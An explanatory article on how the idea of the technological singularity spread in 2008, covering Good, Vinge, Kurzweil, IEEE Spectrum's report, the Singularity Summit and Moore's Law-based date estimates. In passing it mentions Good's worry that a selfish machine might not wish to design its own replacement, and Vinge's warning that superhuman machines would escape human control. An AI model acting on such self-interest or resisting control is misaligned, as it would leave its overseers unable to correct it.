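# The technological singularity in 2008: how it reached mainstream discussion, and the arguments from Moore's Law, brain simulation and cryonics

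## What did "the singularity" mean in 2008?

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than people change the world so fast that earlier ways of forecasting fail. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Most people who argued about the subject in 2008 drew on three later texts: a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The three men did not describe quite the same idea. Enthusiasts also tied the prediction to three separate subjects, namely the growth of computing power, brain simulation and cryonics, the freezing of the dead.

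### Good's intelligence explosion

Good worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, and guessed that the first would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

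Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. If people designed that machine, it could design a better one than they could, and therefore one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not to begin before 2000. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil's book quotes this sentence without the proviso.

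Three years before that paper, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the process more concretely. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, they could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, that of a baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that this would happen in 1978. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and answered that it could be allowed to enlarge itself instead. A reader raised the same worry in 2008 under a blog post by the technologist David Wood.

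The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later distinguished, in *The Singularity*, a machine as intelligent as an average person, one more intelligent than the cleverest person, and one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument needs a separate premise to reach each level, and each premise holds only if no disaster, reluctance or deliberate prevention intervenes. Good's reasoning supports the last step, from somewhat superhuman to vastly superhuman. It gives no reason to think that anyone will build the first machine, or do so by any particular year. The appeals to computing power and to the brain were attempts to supply such reasons.

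Chalmers also separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985. The speed and quality of thought could each increase without the other. To see how speed could explode, suppose that machines take over the engineering of computers and, like the human engineers before them, take two years to double computer speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into four years. Physics rules this out, as Chalmers says, but he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits.

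### Vinge's horizon

Vinge had used the word "singularity" in a magazine article in 1983, but the essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later spread it. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might do so together with their users. Links between computers and people might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Finally, biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

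Every route except the biological one depends on better computer hardware. Hardware had improved so steadily for decades that Vinge expected success within thirty years. He knew that enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge used an analogy with animals to explain why forecasting should fail at that point. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through the possibilities in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. Vinge called a human mind running at high speed weak superhumanity, and he thought that imagining only this was not enough. A dog's mind sped up until it had lived a thousand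 years might still reach no human insight, and strong superhumanity would exceed human intelligence roughly as human intelligence exceeds a dog's. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate honestly.

Vinge was less certain and more pessimistic than his later reputation suggests. Some participants in a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If they were right, Vinge wrote, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and there might never be a singularity. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people had failed to automate the design of better hardware. But he thought that if the singularity could happen, it would, because any government that banned the research would give a rival the advantage.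 He counted human extinction among the possible results.

### Kurzweil's date

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to far more readers. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), which the Kurzweil Library reproduces, defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. The definition does not mention superhuman machines, although they are central to what follows. Kurzweil's main claim is that technology improves exponentially while people expect it to improve in a straight line. He illustrated the mistake with a pond whose lily pads double every few days. When the pads cover less than one per cent of the water, the owner sees no danger and goes on holiday, but seven more doublings multiply them 128 times and cover the pond.

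The claim came with a timetable. Supercomputers would have the raw capacity to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and researchers would have effective software models of it by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, computers would pass the Turing test, conversing in writing so well that a judge could not tell them from a person. The singularity would come in 2045. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, traces that date largely to an extrapolation of how much computation a fixed sum of money would buy.

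Kurzweil's tone was very different from Vinge's. Vinge had warned that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, and believed the resulting civilisation would remain human even when most of its intelligence was no longer biological.

### Three meanings under one word

By 2007, people were using "the singularity" to mean several different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, complained that they were mashing separate theses into "Singularity paste". In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), then called the Singularity Institute, he distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

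He put Kurzweil in the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong form of the claim, change follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular inventions, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, a person would have to play as well as it did.

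The intelligence explosion school descends from Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself in it. Nearly everyone can accept that more intelligence helps in creating still more. The school's stronger claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, just as each splitting atom must split more than one other for a nuclear chain reaction to grow. If the average were 0.9, a single improvement would lead to about ten in all and the process would die out. Above 1, it would keep growing until it met a physical limit. Much of the later dispute is about this average. Good's argument alone cannot settle whether it is above 1, because it shows that a better designer can produce a better design, but not how much better.

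The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims do not. Anyone who extends the curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, is forecasting beyond the horizon and assuming that those machines would not speed the curve up.

Kurzweil accepted one meaning of the singularity and rejected another. He held the strong version of accelerating change, including predicted dates. He knew the argument that nobody can see past the event horizon, but replied that he had found it "difficult, although not impossible" to do so. He then described life beyond it, predicting that by the end of the century the non-biological part of intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. That view is incompatible with the strong form of Vinge's horizon.

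Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made a longer list. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, and found that the same three accounted for most of the use. His review of growth models also gives a compact way to see how acceleration differs from a runaway. Let X be the stock of knowledge, and let it grow at the rate

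X′ = gX^φ

where g is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential: X rises by the same percentage every year and is finite on every date, however distant. If φ is even slightly above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising, and X reaches infinity on a definite date. Sandberg did not expect anything real to become infinite. He took such a result to mean that something outside the model must intervene before then, and he regretted that the mathematical sound of the word had led critics to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical.

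Some writers still used the term more loosely. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson defined a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends". He thought farming and industry had each brought one about, and that machines of merely human ability could cause the next.

### Chips, brains and frozen bodies

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted in 1965 that the number was doubling every year, and he expected chips with 65,000 components by 1975. He later lengthened the interval to about two years. Over a decade, yearly doubling multiplies the count by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. By 2008 the slower rate had roughly held for decades. The law describes what the chip industry has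 achieved, and nothing in physics requires it to hold.

Brain simulation means running a network of model neurons on a computer, whether or not the network reproduces a particular brain. Whole brain emulation is far more ambitious. It would have to reproduce the inner workings of one individual's brain closely enough to behave the same way for the same reasons. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that researchers already had impressive models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and that they would understand every region in detail within twenty years.

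Cryonics is the practice of storing a legally dead person, or only the brain, at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Nobody in 2008 knew how to revive someone stored this way, so people who signed up were betting that much more capable medicine would one day make it possible.

Kurzweil's version of the singularity relied on both growing computing power and the study of the brain. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he wrote that computing power was "necessary but not sufficient". Someone also had to work out how to organise it, and he looked to brain research for that design. Once a machine had both the power and the design, it could begin improving itself, and Good's argument would then apply.

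Even sympathetic readers worried about the design. In *Anticipating the singularity*, Wood (2008) called software arguably the biggest unknown and cited a calculation by Geordie Rose of the computer company D-Wave. To factor a 75-digit number, a 2007 supercomputer using 1977 methods would need ten years, while an Apple II, a home computer from 1977, would need three years using 2007 methods. On that problem, at least, thirty years of better methods had helped more than thirty years of better machines. The Singularity Institute also suspected that artificial intelligence was mainly a software problem and would not "fall to Moore's Law". Chalmers agreed, and his impression was that most neuroscientists thought forecasts based on emulating the brain were too optimistic.

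If that doubt is right, it weakens Kurzweil's timetable much more than the idea of the singularity. Good and Vinge both allowed for machines that were not closely modeled on the brain's anatomy. If brain simulation failed, that would rule out one way of building the first ultraintelligent machine and one way of predicting when the singularity would happen, but it would not affect Good's reasoning about what such a machine could do next.

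Cryonics was meant to let people who died before the singularity still take part in it. Kurzweil promised that after the singularity "our mortality will be in our own hands", and even Vinge thought immortality would be achievable in the best possible outcome. A person who expected the singularity in 2045 but did not expect to live past 2030 would miss it by fifteen years. Cryonics was supposed to preserve the body until the machines, or the medicine they made possible, could repair it.

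Someone who already expects superhuman machines has a reason to consider cryonics, but preserving a brain does nothing to make those machines more likely. People drew the case for cryonics from their belief in the singularity. The hope of rescue gave them a motive for believing, but it was not evidence that the singularity would come. Cryonics also appealed to people who disagreed about how the machines would arrive. Hanson and Yudkowsky spent part of late 2008 debating whether a single artificial intelligence could improve itself explosively, but they agreed about cryonics. The book of their exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, includes a postscript on the subject titled "We Agree: Get Froze".

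## How did the idea reach a wider audience in 2008?

The singularity already had an audience at the start of 2008. Kurzweil's book had sold well, and the Singularity Institute had held two public conferences on the subject. During the year, newspapers, an engineering magazine and a keynote by a senior Intel executive also brought the idea to people who had shown no particular interest in it.

### Kurzweil in the news

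On 15 February the US National Academy of Engineering, a private body that advises the government, published fourteen "grand challenges" for the century. Most were practical aims such as cheap solar energy and clean water. One was to "reverse-engineer the brain", meaning to find out how it works in enough detail to copy its methods. The academy's *21 Century's Grand Engineering Challenges Unveiled* (2008) lists the eighteen members of the committee that chose the challenges. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, chaired the committee, and its members included Kurzweil and Google's co-founder Larry Page.

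The Academy's brain challenge adopted a research goal on which Kurzweil's timetable depended, but not the timetable itself, though an enthusiast could easily take it for an official endorsement. The full text, which the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha (2008) reprinted on his blog as *Reverse-engineer the brain*, does not mention the singularity and sets no date. It criticizes the pioneers of artificial intelligence for paying as little attention to real brains as an aircraft designer who never looked at birds. Much of the rest is about medicine, including implants that might restore memory or help blind people to see. It also acknowledges that nobody had deciphered the code in which nerve cells communicate.

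Reporters were in Boston that weekend for the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In *Machines 'to match man by 2029'*, Briggs (2008) told BBC readers about Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines by 2029 and his prediction that tiny robots in the brain would make people more intelligent. A British newspaper ran much the same story under the headline *Get ready for a scary new world of life-enriching robot implants* (2008).

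In March, Wired published a profile by Gary Wolf, *Futurist Ray Kurzweil pulls out all the stops (and pills) to live* (2008). It opens with Kurzweil, who is sixty and intends to be no older than forty when the singularity arrives. Wolf explains where the idea came from, noting that Vinge added to von Neumann's remark by linking the singularity to improvements in computer hardware, which "put the future on a schedule". But the profile is mainly about Kurzweil's effort to stay alive until the singularity.

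The New York Times followed on 3 June with a column by John Tierney, *The future is now?* (2008), about Kurzweil's appearance at the World Science Festival in New York. Kurzweil pointed a device the size of a mobile phone at the festival brochure, and it read the text aloud. His first reading machine for the blind, in 1976, was as big as a washing machine, and in 2002 he had predicted that a handheld one would arrive in 2008. He was right, although it helped that he was forecasting his own product. His success was much weaker evidence for his other predictions that evening. He said that within ten years a drug would let people eat whatever they liked without gaining weight, and that after fifteen years life expectancy would rise faster than people aged.

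Tierney doubted that the trends in Kurzweil's graphs would hold outside computer science, and he would have been wary of betting on a date. But Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and if Tierney had to take a side, he would back Kurzweil.

Tierney described the singularity as the transition in which people or machines begin evolving into immortal beings with ever-improving software. His column does not include Good's argument about machines that design better machines. General readers were meeting Kurzweil's version of the idea, with the emphasis on immortality.

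### IEEE Spectrum's special report

That promise irritated Glenn Zorpette, the executive editor of IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which gave much of its June issue to a special report on the singularity. According to the advance notice, which Nanowerk carried on 16 May, the report would explore the ground between "fervent believers" and "extreme skeptics". Zorpette was blunter in his introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture* (2008), where he complained of a "drumbeat of respectful and essentially credulous articles in the science press". He wrote that an editor loses self-respect by printing a story about UFOs but loses very little by printing one about the singularity, because some of the people behind it have impressive achievements, though usually in fields unrelated to neuroscience or biology.

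His own case was uneven. When he asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's belief that some people now alive will live indefinitely, he offered no argument, answering only, "Because we all know it's wrong". He then gave better reasons, including the forecasters' poor grasp of neuroscience and their choice of dates that fell conveniently within their own lifetimes. He rejected less than his tone suggests. He regarded the brain as a very powerful and very odd computer, and expected machines to reproduce consciousness eventually. He objected to the timetable and to what he called a fixation on avoiding death.

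Zorpette said that he had looked for contributors who, with a few exceptions, had not publicly embraced or rejected the idea. He included the nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones, the semiconductor researcher Bill Arnold and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann largely to criticize it. The subtitle of Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008) describes the story of the singularity as sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong.

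Other contributors accepted part of the idea. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, whose essay is included in an abridged version of the report on Andy Ross's website, thought that people would one day build a conscious machine, but perhaps not in the way popular scenarios described. The roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT also expected machines to reach human intelligence, but strongly suspected they would not do so before 2030. He thought they would improve generation by generation, which would make the singularity "a period, not an event". The science journalist John Horgan was much harsher and called the vision religious rather than scientific. Hanson's essay on the economics of the singularity appeared in the same issue.

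Vinge, who had the last word, repeated that he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, barring catastrophe. He also added a fifth route to the four in his 1993 essay. The small processors that manufacturers were building into everyday objects might form a network so effective that it counted as a superhuman being. He called this "Digital Gaia" and thought it would be unlike anything human.

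The magazine also collected short verdicts from well-known figures, and Ross reproduces ten of them. Five doubted or rejected the singularity. Gordon Moore called himself a sceptic but admitted he did not know why. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason at all to believe in it, and pointed out that the domed cities and jet packs imagined in his childhood had never arrived. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the handheld computer company Palm, expected machines more intelligent than people but no runaway growth, because exponential growth consumes resources exponentially and always meets a limit. Three others were sympathetic, including the computer designer Gordon Bell, though he had trouble seeing the specific steps that would lead to it. The remaining two were more interested in biology and the health and education of people already alive.

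Readers disagreed about which way the report leaned. Tierney wrote that some of the experts shared Kurzweil's belief in conscious machines, but that most expected them to take more than a few decades. jbcarr83 (2008), who submitted the story to Slashdot, a discussion site popular with programmers, as *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, thought that most of the articles took the view that the singularity would happen. The thread drew 483 comments. Both readings are defensible, since several contributors accepted that machines would match people but few expected it soon.

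The report also included a chart of people's views on the singularity. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Oxford institute where Sandberg worked, complained in an online comment that the chart coloured him green, for a "true believer" who expected the singularity within thirty years. Yet the chart also quoted him, correctly, as giving superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033. The two are not strictly contradictory, because thirty years ran to 2038, but "true believer" is an unusual label for someone who gave less than even odds.

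Despite Zorpette's efforts, the believers' side of the issue still spread. The gadget blog Gizmodo recommended Vinge's essay as a good place to start. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's latest ideas about the singularity* quotes at length his scenario of a "hard takeoff", in which an experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours.

### Intel's keynote

On 21 August, Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, gave a keynote at the Intel Developer Forum in San Francisco, the company's conference for engineers who build on its products. A speech there carried weight because Intel, Moore's company, made the processors in most personal computers. In the headline of its press release, Intel (2008) reported Rattner as saying that the gap between humans and machines "Will Close by 2050".

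The words it quotes from Rattner are more careful. He said "there is speculation" that the world might be approaching a point at which technology advances exponentially, and machines "could even overtake humans in their ability to reason". He was describing other people's views and saying they might be right.

Most of the keynote was about things that Intel's laboratories could already show. Rattner lit a 60-watt bulb wirelessly. One robot hand could sense an object electrically before touching it, as some fish do, and another robot could recognise faces and obey a request as vague as "please clean this mess". A guest from the company Emotiv demonstrated a headset with sixteen sensors that let a player lift an object in a game by thinking about it. The demonstrations fitted the announced theme of bringing people and machines closer together, but had little bearing on whether a machine could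 reason better than a person.

The organisers of the Singularity Summit soon made use of the speech. Eight days later, Klein sent their registration notice, *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)* (2008), to a mailing list of "fellow Singularitarians". It named Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, as a keynote speaker who would examine whether the singularity was plausible. Yudkowsky posted the full press release in *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008). The release said Rattner had explained "why he thinks" the gap will close by 2050, but it then quoted him as saying only that "many people think" machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence in that period. Within a few days of the speech, a view he had attributed to others was being presented as his own forecast.

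### The Summit in San Jose

The Singularity Institute held the Summit on 25 October at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose. Tyler Emerson, who had founded the series in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, led the organisers. Yudkowsky warned his readers that they would have to pay, because earlier Summits had been "media successes" without raising much money. Donors had promised to add two dollars for every dollar spent on registration. IEEE Spectrum was among the event's partners, and Zorpette, who had dismissed the idea in June, came to moderate a discussion.

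The day opened with Vinge answering questions from Bob Pisani, a correspondent for the financial news channel CNBC. Modha, who spoke later, called their conversation the highlight of the day in his blog post *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008). The fullest account of Vinge's remarks is Wood's *The Singularity will go mainstream* (2008). Vinge stood by his forecast that the singularity would happen by 2030, "barring major human disasters". He also said that technology was improving so fast that nobody could predict the future with any certainty, and that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed". He advised planners to work through a range of scenarios instead, and said more of them should read science fiction.

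The date and the warning seem to conflict, because Vinge had based the date on the trend in computer hardware. Most likely, he used the trend only to set a range of years, whereas Kurzweil picked a single year, 2045. A trend can support a rough range without showing what life would be like after the singularity, which someone making a thirty-year plan would need to know. In his essay in the IEEE report, Vinge similarly wrote that using trends for outright forecasting was "asking for embarrassment", but that a couple of them at least raised the possibility of a singularity.

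Rattner gave a talk titled "Countdown to Singularity", but Sonia Arrison (2008), in *Technological Singularity: Utopia or Annihilation?*, a column for TechNewsWorld, reported that he felt a bit "like an accidental tourist" at the conference. She thought he was obviously trying to keep his distance from "whipped-up ideas of utopia". He then talked about Intel's research on chips that use light, digital radios and biological sensors, and told the audience that Moore's Law would hold for at least another decade. By Arrison's account, he gave some credence to the possibility of a machine with strong intelligence, so his unease seems to have been about the other people at the conference.

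The organisers had advertised twenty-one speakers, each with a short slot. The organiser's page, MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, lists fifteen recorded sessions from the day. Four advertised speakers appear in neither that list nor Wood's account: Thiel, Yudkowsky, the robotics researcher Ruzena Bajcsy, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence.

Modha described IBM's attempts to simulate a brain, the economist James Miller discussed how belief in the singularity would change people's behaviour, and Horgan debated Kurzweil. Much of the rest was only loosely related to superhuman machines. The entrepreneur Esther Dyson spoke about personal genomics and, as Wood recalled, compared the understanding of the genome at the time to knowing ninety words of Russian. Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, expected robots to replace waitresses, drivers and teachers.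 Pete Estep ran a foundation whose goal was to connect the human mind to external memory devices. He called himself agnostic because he could not judge whether a singularity was feasible within twenty years. Ben Goertzel of the Singularity Institute came closer to the advertised subject. He was building OpenCog, a system he hoped would lead to general machine intelligence. He planned to start by teaching virtual dogs to dance and progress in stages to virtual scientists that could read vast numbers of papers.

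Audience members reacted differently to the demonstrations. Cynthia Breazeal of MIT showed a film of her robot Leonardo acting on what it had inferred about people's beliefs, including false ones, and Wood heard spontaneous applause. A writer for the website Singularity Hub called the day's demonstrations of machine emotion and social ability "downright pitiful" in a summary reprinted in The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008). The writer still thought interest in the singularity might explode within five years.

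### Wood's forecast

Wood, a British software executive, published his post the day after the Summit. He had helped found Symbian, whose operating system ran on many smartphones of the time. He was already familiar with the subject, and in a comment under the post he mentioned a question raised at a London meeting of the UK Transhumanist Association (UKTA), whose members hoped to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans.

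Wood predicted that the singularity would enter mainstream discussion and stay there, and that anyone who left it out of a long-term business plan or political agenda would increasingly look incompetent. He imagined an investor "just a few years from now" refusing to take a plan seriously because it had no section on how the singularity would affect sales. He said that whether the singularity would actually happen was "a slightly different question". His forecast was about opinion, so it could come true even if the singularity never happened.

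His evidence was the talks, which had persuaded him that the arguments would convince wider and wider groups of people. But the audience had chosen to spend a Saturday at an event run by advocates, and an argument that impresses them may be much less persuasive to a board of directors. Horgan, who had appeared on stage at the Summit, later described it in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* as "a revival meeting for the faithful". He was a committed opponent, but Rattner's discomfort lends his description some support.

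The size of the audience does not show a surge of interest either. The Daily Grail reported a sell-out of 500 people, and Arrison gave the same estimate, but 500 was also the limit the organisers had set. The first Summit, at Stanford in 2006, was free and had room for about 1,800, according to a notice posted on an events site (michaelroyames, 2006, *Singularity Summit at Stanford*). For the second, Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, announced a price of only $50 for two days, to attract a large crowd. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post put that year's ticket income at $50,000, which would mean about a thousand tickets if everyone paid full price. The 2008 Summit sold out in a smaller room, and there is better evidence of growth from 2009, when Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) reported more than 800 people in New York, where a weekend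 ticket cost $498.

Some of the people who wrote about the Summit had ties to it. Modha spoke there, and Arrison would speak at the 2011 Summit. Singularity Hub's Keith Kleiner was about to become a founding member of Singularity University, a new school that Peter Diamandis, the head of the X Prize Foundation, announced from the stage in San Jose. The school was still only a plan in 2008. *I, Robot*, a 2009 magazine profile of Kurzweil, dates the school's launch to February of that year and describes it as a nine-week summer programme.

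Kurzweil's film of *The Singularity Is Near* was also late. Zorpette had expected it in the summer of 2008, with the actress Pauley Perrette and a cast of scientists who had never acted before, but it had still not reached cinemas by the time of the 2009 profile. In the autumn of 2008 the movement gained its own magazine, H+ Magazine (2008), whose first issue included an item on the Emotiv headset that Rattner had shown in August. Researchers interested in machines with general intelligence also began holding an annual conference that year.

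Kurzweil was connected to nearly all of this. He was on the Academy's committee, he was the subject of the articles in Wired and The New York Times, and he had co-founded the Summit. The apparently broad interest in the singularity was therefore to a large extent interest in him. The IEEE report and Rattner's keynote are the best evidence of wider interest, since neither Zorpette nor Rattner was a follower of his. Yet Zorpette commissioned the report partly because he thought other journalists were too easily impressed, and Rattner mentioned the singularity only as speculation before turning to Intel's own products.

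By the end of 2008, an engineer or a regular reader of a serious newspaper could well have heard of the singularity, most likely as a bold prediction by Ray Kurzweil. Investors did not yet reject business plans for leaving it out, as Wood had imagined. Vinge did not think public awareness mattered much to the outcome. He told the Summit that hundreds of thousands of people around the world were already bringing the singularity closer by improving technology in their own fields. Most did not realise this, he said, and made each small improvement because it was worth making.

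## How was Moore's Law used to date the singularity?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion comes without a date. Moore's Law appeared to supply one, because anyone can work out in advance when a quantity that doubles on schedule will pass a given level. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The number of components on a chip doubles at a steady interval.
2. The amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys therefore grows exponentially.
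3. The human brain performs some finite number of operations per second.
4. So that sum will buy a machine with the brain's capacity by a date that anyone can calculate now.

Kurzweil developed the argument from Moore's Law most fully. After attending the San Jose Summit, Grossman (2008) summarized it for Guardian readers in *Will machines outsmart man?* as the claim that enough doublings of processing power will close the gap between machines and people.

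The conclusion concerns hardware only, and leaves open where the software would come from.

### What Moore predicted

Moore's original claim was about cost. In 1965, when he was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a simple chip cost about the same to make and package however many components it held, so adding components lowered the cost of each one. But more complex circuits were more likely to contain a fault, and beyond a certain size the cost of the spoiled chips outweighed the saving. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) calculated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling every year, and he expected it to pass about 1,000 in 1970 and reach 65,000 in 1975. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years. He predicted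 home computers and a kind of portable telephone, but did not predict machines that think.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, examined what had caused the growth. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had fitted about 32 times as many components into the same space. Together these account for a factor of 640, but yearly doubling over sixteen years comes to about 65,000. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface.

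Moore thought the cleverness could give another factor of four at most, while chips would keep getting larger and lines finer as before. He therefore lengthened the doubling time to about two years, a rate he expected by the end of the decade. His figures fit this well. A factor of 640 is a little over nine doublings, which over sixteen years is roughly one every 21 months.

The famous rate was therefore the product of three trends with different causes, and it fell when one of them gave out.

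### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his case on more than chips. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected Moore's Law to end "no later than the year 2019", when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He thought price-performance was a better measure than the number of components because it also captures improvements in the design of the whole computer.

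Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law describes only the last. Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limit. By then a successor has taken over, so computing power per dollar keeps growing exponentially. He thought it obvious that the sixth technology would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

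The growth was also speeding up. Kurzweil found that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He explained this with a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the speed that a dollar buys. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that better computers help people add to W at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself:

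dW/dt = aW

where a is a constant. That is ordinary exponential growth. Next he added N, the amount of money spent on computing, which was itself growing exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = aNW, and now the growth rate rises exponentially too. Kurzweil called the result double exponential growth. (The solution he printed has the square of time in the exponent, which is not a double exponential, but his assumptions do lead to one.)

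The weak point is N, the spending on computers. It can grow faster than the economy for a while, but it cannot exceed the economy, so this source of acceleration has to fade eventually. Kurzweil's projections for the twenty-first century do not show it fading.

### Working out the date

To turn the curve into a date, Kurzweil needed a figure for the brain. He took 100 billion nerve cells, gave each an average of 1,000 connections, and supposed that each connection performs 200 calculations per second:

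10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

The formula he fitted to his 49 machines gives about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second for $1,000 in the year 2000. The brain was therefore ahead by a factor of eight million, or about 23 doublings. More generally, if C is what the money buys in a starting year T₀, B is the capacity of the brain, and d is the doubling time in years, the date is

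T = T₀ + d × log₂(B/C)

The table compares Kurzweil's published dates, which are based on a doubling time that keeps shrinking, with dates calculated from the same starting point assuming a fixed doubling time.

| What the money buys | Kurzweil's date | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2023 | 2046 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2037 | 2040 | 2079 |
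| All human brains for $1,000 | 2049 | 2056 | 2112 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2059 | 2073 | 2145 |

His later date of 2045 for the singularity itself falls on the part of such a curve that depends most on the assumption that doubling keeps getting faster.

Because computing power is assumed to grow exponentially, the predicted date varies with the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing capacity. If Kurzweil's estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, computers need about ten more doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That adds 20 years at a two-year doubling time, 10 years at a one-year doubling time, and between eight and nine years on his own accelerating curve. His claim that even errors of several orders of magnitude would move the date by relatively few years was therefore justified, provided that his doubling time was right.

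That helped him, because nobody knew how many operations per second the brain performs. In his essay for the IEEE report, Horgan multiplied a quadrillion connections by ten pulses per second and got 10¹⁶, half of Kurzweil's total. The two totals are close partly by luck, since Kurzweil assumed a tenth as many connections, each working twenty times as fast. Horgan also quoted the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspected that brains compute at scales above and below the single cell, through genes and hormones among other things, and that the true figure might be many orders of magnitude higher. The most pessimistic guess that Vinge reported in 1993 was that computers fell short by a factor of ten billion, a gap that would take 33 doublings to close, or 66 years at two years per doubling.

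The doubling time matters far more, because it multiplies the whole wait. Changing it from one year to two moves the first date in the table by 23 years. A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move it less at either rate. Kurzweil's projections also assume that special-purpose circuits could perform the brain's kind of calculation at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor, which he estimated would bring the date forward by about six years.

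### Why an exponential never becomes infinite

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. By Sandberg's formula, exponential growth (φ = 1) never reaches such a point, while growth with any larger φ does. Solving the equations shows why. For exponential growth dx/dt = kx, where k is a constant, and the solution is

x(t) = x₀e^(kt)

This is finite for every date t, and so is Kurzweil's double exponential. He said growth would stay finite and would only look infinite to people who could not keep up with it.

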